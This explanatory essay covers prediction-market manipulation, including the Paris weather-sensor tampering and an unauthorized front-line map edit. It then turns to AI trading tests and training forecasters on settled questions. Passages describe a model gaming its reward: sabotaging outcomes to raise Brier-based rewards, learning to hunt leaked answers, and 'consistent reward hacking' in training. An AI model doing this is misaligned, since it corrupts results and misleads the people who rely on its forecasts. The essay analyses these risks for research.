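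The argument assumes that the manipulator can't change what the contract pays. That assumption fails for five-minute bitcoin contracts, so the manipulator can profit at the expense of informed traders. Suppose Up costs 30 cents near the close because bitcoin is below the line, and a well-informed trader sells it at that price. If a push follows, Up wins about 54% of the time, judging by the table, so the seller loses an average of 24 cents despite having been right about bitcoin. Traders who would have corrected the price learn to stay away, much as Polymarket's market makers withdrew their offers.

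The two models also treat informed traders differently. In Hanson and Oprea's model, manipulation makes information more profitable. In the model of Dai and colleagues, informed traders arrive at a fixed rate, and the manipulator replaces any who would have traded in the last moments. That simplification alone makes the closing bitcoin price less informative, even if she never tries to move it. The theoretical finding that manipulation damages the bitcoin price therefore depends partly on the model's assumptions, but the overturned outcomes were observed in the data.

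Whether manipulation corrects itself depends on whether the manipulator can change only the market price or also the official result. Someone who spends a fortune buying contracts on an election candidate raises the contracts' price for a while, but the purchases don't add votes to the count, so other traders can profit by betting against the buyer.

### A thermometer in Paris and a map of Ukraine

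In the bitcoin case the official record was accurate. The traders moved bitcoin's price, if only for a few seconds, so the event in the contract happened. A bettor can also profit if the record is false.

French authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with temperature readings at Charles de Gaulle airport, which Polymarket used to settle bets on the city's daily high. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of April 6 and by 5°C on the evening of April 15, each time setting the site's high for the day. Airport staff also rely on these readings for flight safety, so false ones could hurt people other than bettors.

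*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim for CNN, reports that the national weather agency, Météo-France, filed a criminal complaint about tampering with an automated data system. The agency told DL News that it had based the complaint on "physical findings" at one of its instruments and on an analysis of the sensor data. That is more evidence than suspicious-looking readings alone, but a complaint isn't a finding that any particular person tampered with the station, and these reports date from April 2026, when the investigation had just begun. Online rumours about the method were unverified at the time. The travel-trade outlet Travel Extra states one of them as fact in its headline, although the agency's quoted statement doesn't confirm it.

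Reports disagree on how much the bettors won. Euronews (2026) reports that one user made almost €30,000 from the April 6 reading alone. Travel Extra reports total winnings of $34,000 (€29,069) for both days, including $21,000 for one trader on April 15. Because the two euro figures are so close, Euronews probably attributed the two-day total to the first day. If so, the April 6 winnings were about $13,000. Euronews also dates the second jump to April 19, while the other reports say April 15.

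According to Travel Extra, traders put the chance of a temperature above 18°C at about 1% on both days. An honest forecaster who gave the same estimate would have received a Brier score of 0.98 each time, almost the worst possible, even though the forecast may have been right about the actual temperature in Paris. The outlet adds that "authorities" moved the data source to another airport, Le Bourget, though presumably Polymarket made that decision for its own contracts. The move helps only if the new location is harder to interfere with than the old one.

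The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, publishes an online map of the front line in Ukraine, and Polymarket used it to settle contracts on whether Russia would capture particular places. One contract, on the town of Myrnohrad, was due to expire on November 15, 2025. The technology news site 404 Media reported that around the time the contract was settled, the map briefly showed a Russian advance there, which then disappeared. The institute confirmed that someone had made an unauthorized edit on the night of November 15–16, and said it had removed the edit before the next day's work began.

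The institute's statement establishes that the edit was improper, but not that a bettor made or arranged it. The edit had to stay on the map for only a few hours to affect a contract settled that night. Analysts who consulted the map the next morning saw the corrected version.

These cases require different checks. Investigators could compare the sudden jump at the Paris station with other temperature data, which showed different figures on April 6, according to Euronews. Comparing the institute's map with another map might also have helped, but front lines are uncertain and mapmakers often disagree in good faith, so the institute's own editing history was better evidence. Neither check would have found an error in the bitcoin case, because the exchanges agreed on the price and nobody had altered the data.

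### Scoring rules when the forecaster can act

Prediction markets aren't the only systems that can reward interference. A Brier score rewards an honest forecast only on the assumption that the forecaster has no influence over the outcome. When the reward is 1 minus the Brier score, an honest forecaster facing a true chance p can expect

1 − p(1 − p).

The forecaster's expected reward is lowest when p is one half and highest when p is 0 or 1. A forecaster who can change p gains by making the outcome more certain, and with this reward either direction works equally well.

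Suppose an employee is asked to forecast whether a product will ship on time. If the employee puts the chance at 60% and reports it honestly, the expected reward is 0.76. If the employee secretly sabotages the project, lowering the chance to 5%, and reports that honestly, the expected reward rises to 0.95. Working hard enough to raise the chance to 95% would earn the same expected reward, but sabotage usually takes less effort. The same calculation applies to a model trained on this reward if it can affect the outcome before the ruling.

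Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, looked for scoring rules that avoid this. The employee example suggests one way to do it. The company could add a bonus of 1 whenever the product ships on time. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so honesty is still the best policy, but the expected reward becomes

1 − p(1 − p) + p = 1 + p².

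The employee's expected payoff now rises steadily with p, the chance that the product ships. It is 1.36 when p is 60% and only about 1.00 when p is 5%, so sabotage loses money. With a bonus smaller than 1, the employee could still gain a little by making failure certain if the product was already very unlikely to ship.

This kind of protection is expensive. If any one of twenty employees making forecasts could sabotage the project, each needs a reason not to. Shi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the cost of a safe scheme relative to an unsafe one grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

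The Paris and Ukrainian cases also show a weakness of bonuses for good outcomes. The company can pay only on the *recorded* outcome, so the bonus gives an employee who can falsify the shipping log more reason to record a failure as a success. The bonus aligns the employee's interests with the company's only if the company can trust the log.

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If a respected analyst announces that a bank is likely to fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes this with a function φ. If the expert announces a probability q, the true probability becomes φ(q). The forecast is accurate if φ(q) = q, meaning that the announced probability is still correct after people have reacted to it.

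A small invented example shows how badly the Brier score can work here. Suppose that φ(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q. The chance that the bank fails is then 20% if the analyst announces 0, and 80% if the analyst announces 1. The only accurate announcement is 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. But the expected Brier score for announcing q works out as

φ(q)(1 − φ(q)) + (q − φ(q))² = 0.20 + 0.20q(1 − q).

The expected score is 0.25 at q = 0.5 but only 0.20 at q = 0 and q = 1, so the accurate announcement gets the worst score of all. An analyst who cares only about the score should announce that the bank will certainly fail or that it certainly won't, and either announcement will be wrong by 20 percentage points.

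*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* proposes combining scores with audits, in which the user investigates some forecasts and penalises experts who fail. Under that model, the usual rules for rewarding honesty still don't deter manipulation, but a simple alternative class of rules does. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) doesn't rely on audits. It shows that for yes-or-no questions, a suitable rule can bring the forecast with the best expected score as close as desired to an accurate one, provided that the forecast's influence is limited. In the paper's simulations of a simple setting, however, errors were often larger than 5 to 10%.

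*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with experts who also have a stake in the decision their forecast will inform. An engineer whose department will get the contract if a bridge is declared unsafe has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and an ordinary scoring rule doesn't account for that incentive. To keep the engineer honest, the reward for an accurate forecast has to outweigh the value of the contract, which may be far more than anyone would normally pay for a forecast.

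The yes-or-no result doesn't extend to questions with more than two possible answers. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for these questions, no scoring rule can guarantee that the best announcement will be close to an accurate one. One example is an election with three serious candidates, where a published forecast might persuade some voters to abandon the candidate in third place.

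## What have trading tests of AI agents shown?

Language models have mostly lost money when researchers let them trade on prediction markets. Losses alone are weak evidence of whether an agent took shortcuts, because it could profit from a quirk in the rules on some trades and lose more on the rest. Profits don't prove that an agent forecasts well either, since it can make money with forecasts that are worse than guessing.

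### Six models with real money

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received the current prices, the settlement rules, its own positions and its recent results. It could search the web, keep notes and place orders. The researchers prompted the models to maximize profit, by holding contracts to settlement or reselling them as prices moved, and to check which side of a contract wins under which conditions.

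All six lost money. The win rate in the table is the share of settled positions that made a profit.

| Model | Return | Win rate | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% | 361 |
| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | −20.0% | 51.9% | 424 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% | 452 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% | 886 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% | 664 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% | 129 |

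Zhang and colleagues say accurate prediction was the main reason some models did better than others. The win rates support this only weakly. GLM-4.7 lost the least money even though it won fewer than a third of its settled positions. The rank correlation between win rate and return is 0.66, and random rankings of six models would produce a correlation at least that high about 9% of the time. A win rate also means little without the prices paid, since a trader who wins only 15% of the time still makes money on 10-cent contracts that pay $1.

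Trading costs could explain a good part of the losses. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) gives a fee formula for Kalshi that works out to 1.75 cents per contract when a trader accepts an offer at 50 cents. Zhang and colleagues add that the gap between buying and selling prices is often 2 to 5 cents. Buying at 50 cents and immediately selling at 48 therefore costs about 5.5 cents including both fees, or 11% of the stake. An agent that did this twice with its whole account would lose about a fifth of it, even if it made no bad forecasts. The models in the test closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early, so they paid these costs often.

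### Could a model have gamed the score?

Live markets prevent one kind of cheating that tests built from old questions allow, because no model can have memorized the answer to a question about tomorrow. Zhang and colleagues make a broader claim, that live markets provide "objective ground truth that cannot be gamed or overfitted". But this "ground truth" is the exchange's ruling, and agents still had several ways to predict the ruling without predicting the event.

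Weather accounted for 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions, although only five of the 29 series of contracts were about weather, including the daily highs in New York and Miami. Zhang and colleagues describe the Kalshi test as largely a weather-forecasting benchmark. The results depend heavily on one kind of source, so a model that had learned how official stations average and round their readings could have scored better without knowing any more about the weather. Each model had the settlement rules and a list of recent outcomes in every cycle, and could write down any pattern it noticed.

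The decision interval ruled out most speed advantages. A model that acts every 15 minutes can't exploit a delay of a third of a second, and each order relied on prices from the start of the cycle, which could be out of date by the time the model decided. A model could still use the hours between the afternoon's peak temperature and the close of trading to look up the day's readings, but other traders could do the same and had probably moved the price already.

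The models had no practical way to alter a temperature report, because they could use only the exchange, a search tool and their notes, and their bets were small.

The claim about overfitting is also too strong. The researchers refined the shared prompt in response to mistakes the models had made, which is sensible but fits the prompt partly to these markets. The 700 settled positions also contain less evidence than 700 independent forecasts would, because some of them were related. Grok 4.20, for example, was up 15.5% on February 6 after 17 days of correct predictions, but on February 11 it lost 9% of its account in about five hours when several related positions settled against it.

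These agents didn't make an overall profit, through a shortcut or otherwise. They may still have tried one, and somebody could investigate this because Zhang and colleagues kept the models' reasoning, searches and notes from every cycle.

### The same models on Polymarket

From February 9, the six models also had real-money accounts on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for markets. Zhang and colleagues report an average return of −1.1% on Polymarket, compared with −22.6% on Kalshi over the same weeks. They conclude that platform design has a profound effect.

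The two averages don't cover the same weeks or the same models. The −22.6% matches the average Kalshi return over all 57 days for the five models that traded on Polymarket. The −1.1% average for Polymarket includes a zero from Grok 4.1 Fast, which never traded there. Without it, the average is −1.4%. The published figures allow a fairer comparison for February 15 to March 9, most of the shared period. In those weeks, the five models lost about 11% of their starting money on Kalshi.

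That is still a large difference, but the models also traded only about a third as often on Polymarket. An agent that doesn't trade loses nothing, so a small loss may reflect caution more than skill. Grok 4.20 had the highest win rate in the study, 71.4% on Polymarket, but it made only 18 trades and still lost 1.85%.

### What profit says about forecasting

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* derives an exact relation between accuracy and profit. For a yes-or-no contract, let p be the true chance of a Yes ruling, q the forecaster's probability and x the price. Suppose the forecaster buys 2(q − x) Yes contracts, where a negative number means buying No. The average profit before trading costs is

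2(q − x)(p − x) = [(x − p)² − (q − p)²] + (q − x)².

The part in square brackets is how much better the forecaster's expected Brier score is than the market's. The last part measures how much the forecaster disagrees with the market. It is never negative, so a forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still make money.

In the paper's example, the price is 50 cents, the forecaster says 90% and the true chance is 60%. The bracket is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, and the disagreement adds 0.16. The forecaster was badly overconfident but still makes a profit of 0.08 because it picked the right side.

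A forecaster who is more accurate than the market can also lose money. Suppose contracts that pay $1 if their outcome happens cost 10, 89 and 1 cents for three possible outcomes. The forecaster gives the outcomes chances of 61%, 39% and 0%, and their true chances are 5%, 10% and 85%. The forecaster has a better expected Brier score than the market, but the contract that looks like a bargain to it is the 10-cent one, which is worth only 5 cents.

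In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much a trading agent's results can depend on its betting alone. They replayed the stored forecasts of Raven-Agent, their own trading agent on Polymarket, under five trading rules, keeping the forecasts, prices and times the same in every run.

| Trading rule | Return |
|---|---|
| $10 on every contract that the forecast makes look cheap | −10.7% |
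| The same contracts, with more money on those that look cheapest | −55.5% |
| $10 only when the forecast beats the price by more than 5 points | −9.3% |
| $10 on contracts that pass checks on data, confidence, liquidity and total exposure | −4.7% |
| The same checked contracts, with stakes set by Raven-Agent's own formula | +15.9% |

The last two rules bought the same 42 contracts. One lost $20 and the other made $131, only because they staked different amounts on each contract. The forecasts were poor. Their Brier score on resolved markets was 0.329, worse than the 0.25 an agent would have scored by answering 50% every time. Even the forecasts for contracts that passed the checks scored 0.258.

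Wang and colleagues estimate that the 15.9% could plausibly have been anywhere from 3.8% to 30%, but their estimate assumes the 42 trades were independent. The archive is too small to justify recommending the formula, but it does show that an agent can make a profit even when its forecasts are worse than a coin flip.

A steady profit over many unrelated bets, after costs, would be good evidence that an agent knew something the price didn't reflect. That knowledge might be about the event itself, the wording of the bet, or the thermometer used to settle a bet on the weather. Replaying stored forecasts, as Wang and colleagues did, can't show which, because any knowledge of the rules has already influenced the forecasts.

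### Removing the market, or removing the trading

*PredictionMarketBench* keeps the market fixed, rather than the forecasts, by letting any agent trade against the same recording. Arora and Malpani recorded the offers and trades for four Kalshi events in January 2026: a bitcoin price, a New York high temperature, college football and a professional football game. They gave each agent $1,000 per event and let it act every five minutes.

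GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, lost 2.77%. A simple program made 1.67% by buying when a price fell unusually far below its recent average and selling when it rose unusually far above it. The program had no information about football or the weather, so it made money without forecasting any event. But $64 of its $67 profit came from the bitcoin contracts, and four events are far too few to show that the method works.

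In a replay, the outcomes already exist, so an agent could look them up or remember them instead of predicting them. Live trading avoids this problem. Arora and Malpani let agents look up historical weather data for the moment they are replaying. That is harmless if the service returns only what people knew at that time, but an archive that included later readings would reveal the day's high temperature. A newer model might have the football results in its training data. The simulator also leaves out network delays, which would make any strategy that depends on speed look better than it is.

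*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) removes trading from the test. Agents submit probabilities for about seven Polymarket questions per round. Each agent first posts a scrambled version of its answers, which it can't change, and reveals the answers after the deadline. Agents are scored on their Brier advantage over the market price at the deadline, so bet sizing and well-timed sales can't help.

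An agent still gets full credit for knowing the rules and how outcomes are measured. The benchmark takes its outcomes from Polymarket, including those that UMA's voters decide. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call this "trustless" because the organizers can't change a result, though UMA's voters can. Rounds also favour heavily traded markets, which draw more disputes. The sample agent makes its forecasts in the ten minutes before the deadline, when it can use the latest news.

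An agent's owner could also improve its apparent result by moving the market price. Suppose the true chance of an event is 60%, the market price is 60 cents and the agent predicts 60%. Its expected advantage over the market is zero. If its owner pushes the price down to 50 cents just before the deadline, the market's expected Brier score gets worse by 0.01, and the agent appears to have beaten the market by that much. Every other agent in the round gains the same 0.01, so the ranking wouldn't change, and moving a busy market is expensive. But Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect developers to show these records to buyers, who may care more about beating the market than about rank.

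Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an agent needs about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a true advantage of 0.02, and about 1,400 for an advantage of 0.01. In the invented example of the city that might reach 88°F, knowing how rulings relate to events improved the expected score by 0.026. A couple of hundred such questions might reveal an advantage of that size, but better weather forecasting could produce the same score. The paper's leaderboard is a simulation that uses real models' names as labels, so it isn't evidence of how well those models forecast.

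### Agents that read the rules

A few published traces show language models using the resolution rules in their forecasts. In March 2026, Raven-Agent considered a Polymarket contract on whether crude oil would reach $100 by the end of the month. The market put the chance at 65.4%. The agent started from that figure and recorded each adjustment:

- It took off 20 points because the contract used the futures exchange's official settlement price and ignored higher prices during the day.
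- It took off 17 because a note on the event page put oil only above "70+".
- It took off 10 because there were only 11 days left.
- It took off 0.4 because the comments contained no new information.

The agent's estimate was 18%, compared with a market price of 65%. According to the agent's own record of its reasoning, about two-fifths of that gap came from the rules. This adjustment is hard to defend because the market price was already an estimate of the ruling, made by traders who could read the same rules. Taking off another 20 points makes sense only if many of those traders hadn't read them. The note about oil was probably also out of date, since a 65% price would be very strange if oil had been in the seventies with 11 days to go.

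*Can AI Reason About Politics?*, a political scientist's account of building a Kalshi agent from Anthropic's models, has a more convincing example. The agent gave a higher probability than the market did to Donald Trump adding himself to Mount Rushmore, partly because the contract required only an executive order, without any carving.

The builder's one completed trade was on whether the Trump administration would release more documents about Jeffrey Epstein by December 28. In a debate among several models, GPT-5.2 pointed out that even a small release might count. Partly for that reason, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its estimate of the probability of a release from 12% to 18%. The builder bought No at 50 cents and sold above 80 before any ruling, for a gain of about 60%.

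The agent understood the rules but made some basic mistakes. For example, it gave the Republicans a 52.9% chance of winning both houses of Congress in 2026 because it believed the election had already taken place.

### The missing measurement

Other tests of trading agents don't show where the profits come from either. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts in which agents running on the model Qwen3-235B traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days, and a second group that traded from June to August. Neither group showed any ability to predict prices, but the agents were trading crypto assets and derivatives, so there was no ruling to predict.

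*AlphaOpsBench* uses Polymarket data from June to September 2026. It groups trading strategies by the source of their payoff when removing duplicates, but it doesn't break down profits by source. When a model had to turn simple trading ideas into programs, only 55 of 360 attempts passed every check, so a program's profit may have nothing to do with the idea it was supposed to test.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* reports a positive return from an agent that traded real money on Kalshi for a month. The trial tested whether a betting formula could stay profitable despite fees and thin markets, not the agent's knowledge. One of the paper's authors works at Kalshi Research.

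Poor forecasting is becoming a less likely explanation for agents' trading losses. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI forecasters with professionals on Metaculus, a forecasting site where participants don't have to trade. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team trailed the professionals by 20.03 points per question. By summer 2026, the gap was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

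No published study appears to sort agents' prediction-market profits by rules, measurement, timing and knowledge of the event. Stock-market researchers already do something similar. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) describes earlier work on Chinese stocks, which found that most of what language-model agents earned came from the market's general movement and from popular investing styles, such as buying recent winners. An agent that only holds stocks can look skilled when the market is rising.

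For prediction markets, the accounting could start from one line. Let R be the ruling and E the event, each 1 for Yes and 0 for No, and let x be the price of a Yes contract. The profit before costs is

R − x = (E − x) + (R − E).

The first bracket is what the trade would have earned if the event had decided the payment, and the second is what the ruling added or took away. The trader who paid 76 cents in the Strategy dispute lost all of it because the ruling was No, even though the sale had happened. That loss splits into a gain of 24 cents on the event and a loss of $1 on the ruling. The seller of that contract gained 76 cents despite being wrong about the event.

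To fill in E, researchers would need a separate record of what happened, such as readings from a second thermometer. They could estimate the value of timing by repricing each trade at, say, the price an hour later and seeing how much profit disappeared. They would also have to read the agents' reasoning, because an agent can gain from an odd ruling by luck.

Such a study would need many trades. If only about one Polymarket market in a thousand gets a contested ruling, a test the size of Prediction Arena would probably contain one or none. Temperature contracts are more promising because rounding can change the outcome whenever the day's high falls near a boundary.

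## What does training on settled questions teach a model?

When developers train a forecaster on questions that have already settled, the recorded answers determine how the model changes. Researchers call this outcome-based training. It differs from a trading test, which tests a model without changing it.

### From a settled question to a changed model

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic used Thinking Machines' training service to improve gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The process has five steps.

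1. Collect questions with known answers. Mantic used a language-model pipeline to write about 10,000 questions on whether an event would happen by a given date. They ran from August 2024 to December 2025, after the model's own knowledge ended.
2. Hide whatever came after a cut-off date. Mantic's research agents gathered background on each question before training and stored it in the prompt.
3. Sample several forecasts. The model made eight attempts at each question.
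4. Score each attempt against the ruling. Mantic used the Brier score.
5. Update the model. The algorithm strengthens the attempts that beat the question's average, then moves on to the next batch of 64 questions.

Mantic also tried a logarithmic score, which rewards honesty too, but found training less stable. A Brier score never exceeds 1, but the penalty under a logarithmic score has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can outweigh the rest of a batch.

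Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. That put it marginally ahead of the best general models in the comparison. But 18.8% of similar questions in the previous tournament had resolved to Yes, and a forecaster who gave that probability for every question would have scored 22.3, more than half the untrained model's score, without reading the questions.

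### The pull toward the ruling

Take the invented city with a 70% chance of reaching 88°F but only a 54% chance of a Yes ruling. If p is the chance of a Yes ruling and the model states q, its expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The model controls only q. Stating 0.70, the honest probability of the event, lowers the average reward per question by (0.70 − 0.54)² = 0.0256 compared with stating 0.54. The slope of the expected reward is 2(p − q), so training pushes the forecast towards 0.54, and pushes harder the further away it is. Another scoring rule wouldn't remove this push, because a rule that rewards honest probabilities gives the highest expected reward for the probability of what the grader records, even when that differs from the probability of the event.

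On a single question, though, the push is hard to distinguish from noise. The ruling is Yes 54% of the time, and the forecast of 0.70 then earns 0.122 more than the forecast of 0.54. When the ruling is No, it earns 0.198 less, so it does worse on average. It would take about 150 questions of this kind for the average advantage of saying 0.54 to reach twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation).

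Contested Polymarket rulings are too rare to teach a model how UMA's voters think, since a training set of 2,000 questions would contain about two. But a pattern such as a weather station that runs cool can affect every question in a series.

The easiest pattern to learn is that most things people ask about don't happen by the deadline. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 1,499 questions, of which 29% resolved to Yes. The models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%. Subtracting a constant from all of a model's forecasts to correct this would have improved its Brier score by roughly 0.006 to 0.016, without adding any information about any event. For comparison, the gap between GPT-5 and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro was 0.015. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) also warns that a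 constant forecast can score well when one answer is much more common.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) trains on market prices instead of final rulings because single outcomes are noisy. If the price in the example is 54 cents, a forecast of 0.70 gets the same penalty of 0.0256 every time, so the model can learn faster. But the price is the crowd's estimate of the ruling, so the model still learns to forecast 0.54. It also learns to copy the crowd's mistakes, such as the 80-cent price on Strategy's bitcoin sale.

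### When the answer is already in the reading

Suppose an agent has an average Brier score of 0.20, and a fifth of its test questions have answers on pages it can reach. If it finds those answers and scores 0 on those questions, its average becomes

0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16.

The agent's score improves by nearly as much as the 0.045 gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro in Bosse and colleagues' test, even though the agent is no better at forecasting.

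Leakage does more damage in training because it changes which habits the model acquires. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times. Seven attempts earn 0.80, and in the eighth the model finds the answer and earns 1.00. The average is 0.825, so the algorithm strengthens the search that found the answer and weakens the seven real forecasts, which scored below average. Over thousands of questions, this trains the model to look for leaks, which doesn't help it predict events that haven't happened yet.

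Developers often try to prevent leakage with a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this method on 393 settled questions from Metaculus. They asked Google only for pages from before each question opened, and had a language model grade how much each of the 38,879 results revealed about the answer. For 41% of the questions, at least one page directly revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo the figure was 55%.

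They then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned such a page. It scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with only pages that leaked strongly. If leaks had that effect on 41% of questions, they would lower an average score of 0.242 to about 0.187. The effect on a working agent may be smaller, since it would read clean pages too. The same model graded the leaks and made the forecasts, although human reviewers agreed with 76% of its grades on a sample of 134 pages.

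Some of the leaks came from pages that publishers had later edited. For a question about North Korean missile tests with a cut-off in November 2021, Google returned a database page from 2017 that listed launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information but whose "related articles" section mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on a page doesn't always catch these leaks, since one page gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.

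Search ranking can leak information about later events even when all the pages are old. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster in 2018 would probably have seen different results.

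The way developers choose questions can give away answers too. Suppose a dataset contains only questions that settled by January 2024, and one asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. The answer has to be Yes, because a No couldn't be final until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had settled early in this way, and that at least 10% of another were trivial for a similar reason.

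Hindsight can also affect the wording when someone writes questions from old news. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a particular Detroit street in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would ask beforehand. The dataset's creators added altered versions with the opposite answer, but simple classifiers could still get more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right by using such shortcuts.

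Finally, the model may remember the answer. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call this parametric leakage, as opposed to leakage through the material a model reads. A model's stated cut-off is only a rough guide to what it knows. Paleka and colleagues got a version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 to describe a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15, though it might have guessed the date from earlier reports. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) aims to measure how much remembered answers inflate test scores, using questions that settled before and after a model's training cut-off and crowd forecasts as a measure of difficulty.

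Training on questions that are still open avoids most of these problems. *FutureWorld* (2026) has agents make forecasts and calculates their rewards once the answers are known. This means waiting for each answer, which rules out most questions about next year.

### A trained forecaster and a gap of 0.002

Mantic's model read background that other agents had gathered. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, to choose its own searches. The training made one pass through 2,113 settled Polymarket questions, with eight attempts at each. The reward was 1 minus the Brier score. They then tested the model on 265 questions that settled after all the training questions had.

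The researchers kept only questions whose price at the cut-off was between 10 and 90 cents, and they hid the price from the model. The crowd hadn't effectively settled any of these questions, so a low score is hard to achieve.

| Forecaster | All 265 questions | 104 priced at 30–70 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |
| 50% on every question | 0.250 | 0.250 |
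| Market price at the cut-off | 0.189 | 0.232 |

Afifi and colleagues present the first two rows as a win over every frontier model they tested. They also report larger leads of 0.019 to 0.032 over Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Gemini models. They give no margin of error for the 0.002 gap, but Bosse and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate. Bosse's team compared two versions of one forecaster on 500 questions and found a gap of 0.009, with the same version ahead in 94.4% of resampled datasets. That implies a standard error of about 0.006 on 500 questions, or 0.008 on 265.

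If the same holds here, two equally good forecasters would differ by 0.002 or more about 80% of the time, and it would take about 16,000 questions for a gap that small to reach twice its standard error. So the test can't show which model is better. It does show that a trained model can roughly match Claude Opus 4.5 under these conditions at about 5% of the cost, although both did slightly worse than answering 50% to every question.

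Those poor scores are some evidence against leakage, since leaked answers would have improved them. The researchers used three filters to prevent it. The first blocked prediction-market sites, the second removed results and lines with dates after the cut-off, and the third had the language model Claude Haiku decide whether to keep each remaining result. To check the third filter, they ran five candidate models on cases with known correct decisions. Haiku made no mistakes, and the other four tended to throw out valid evidence rather than let answers through.

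A perfect score is more reassuring with more cases, a number the paper gives only in its online repository. With 30 cases, a true error rate as high as 10% would still be plausible, while with 300 the limit would be about 1%. The check also covers only one filter's decisions about individual pages, so it can't detect hints from search ranking. The cut-off dates might contain hints too, because the researchers set each one 7 to 90 days before the question resolved. If they counted back from the actual ruling rather than from the deadline, a March cut-off on a question with a December deadline would suggest that the question resolved Yes early.

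Strict filtering can leave an agent with too little to read to show much research skill. In one published example, two of Claude Opus 4.5's three searches returned nothing, and a filter rejected the page the model tried to open. El Lahib and colleagues' clean pages were barely more useful than no pages at all.

The clearest effects of the training were on how the model answered. It went from submitting a forecast 79% of the time to almost always, which is easy to learn because submitting no forecast scores 0.55 and answering "50%" scores 0.75. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right, fell from 0.185 to 0.128. It also searched less, making 2.25 attempts per question instead of 3.8.

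In one published example, the trained model forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026. It had reached 8% when it found an article about ongoing nuclear negotiations and jumped to 75%. It then noted that the rules required Trump to attend in person and that the talks were going through intermediaries, and it submitted 20%. The ruling was No. An agent that forecast only whether diplomacy would continue could have been right about that and still scored much worse. In its first step, the model also wrote a reminder to keep "outcome words" out of its search to avoid later information, though it's unclear from the example whether this came from training or from its instructions.

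### Rewarding the reasoning instead

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) argues that outcome-only rewards may reinforce shortcuts, because a lucky guess can score as well as a sound forecast. If an event has a 70% chance and the ruling is Yes, an attempt that invents a source and forecasts 95% scores 0.998, while one that weighs the evidence and forecasts 70% scores 0.91. The algorithm therefore reinforces the attempt that invented a source.

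Over many such questions the luck evens out, and a forecast of 70% earns an average score of 0.79, compared with 0.73 for a forecast of 95%. Noise alone slows training but doesn't bias it. But more data strengthens a shortcut that does predict rulings, such as using leaked answers or habitually answering No to anything with a deadline.

There is some direct evidence that training on settled questions can teach a model to seek reward without reasoning properly. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small model to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. Starting with outcome rewards alone led to "consistent reward hacking" and incomplete reasoning, so they added an earlier stage of training on examples of complete arguments. *Advancing Event Forecasting through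 Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long outcome-based training can push forecasts toward 0% or 100%, which it treats as a likely sign that the model isn't properly searching or reasoning. Repeated passes through the same questions would also let a model memorize their answers. Afifi and colleagues reduced this risk by making only one pass.

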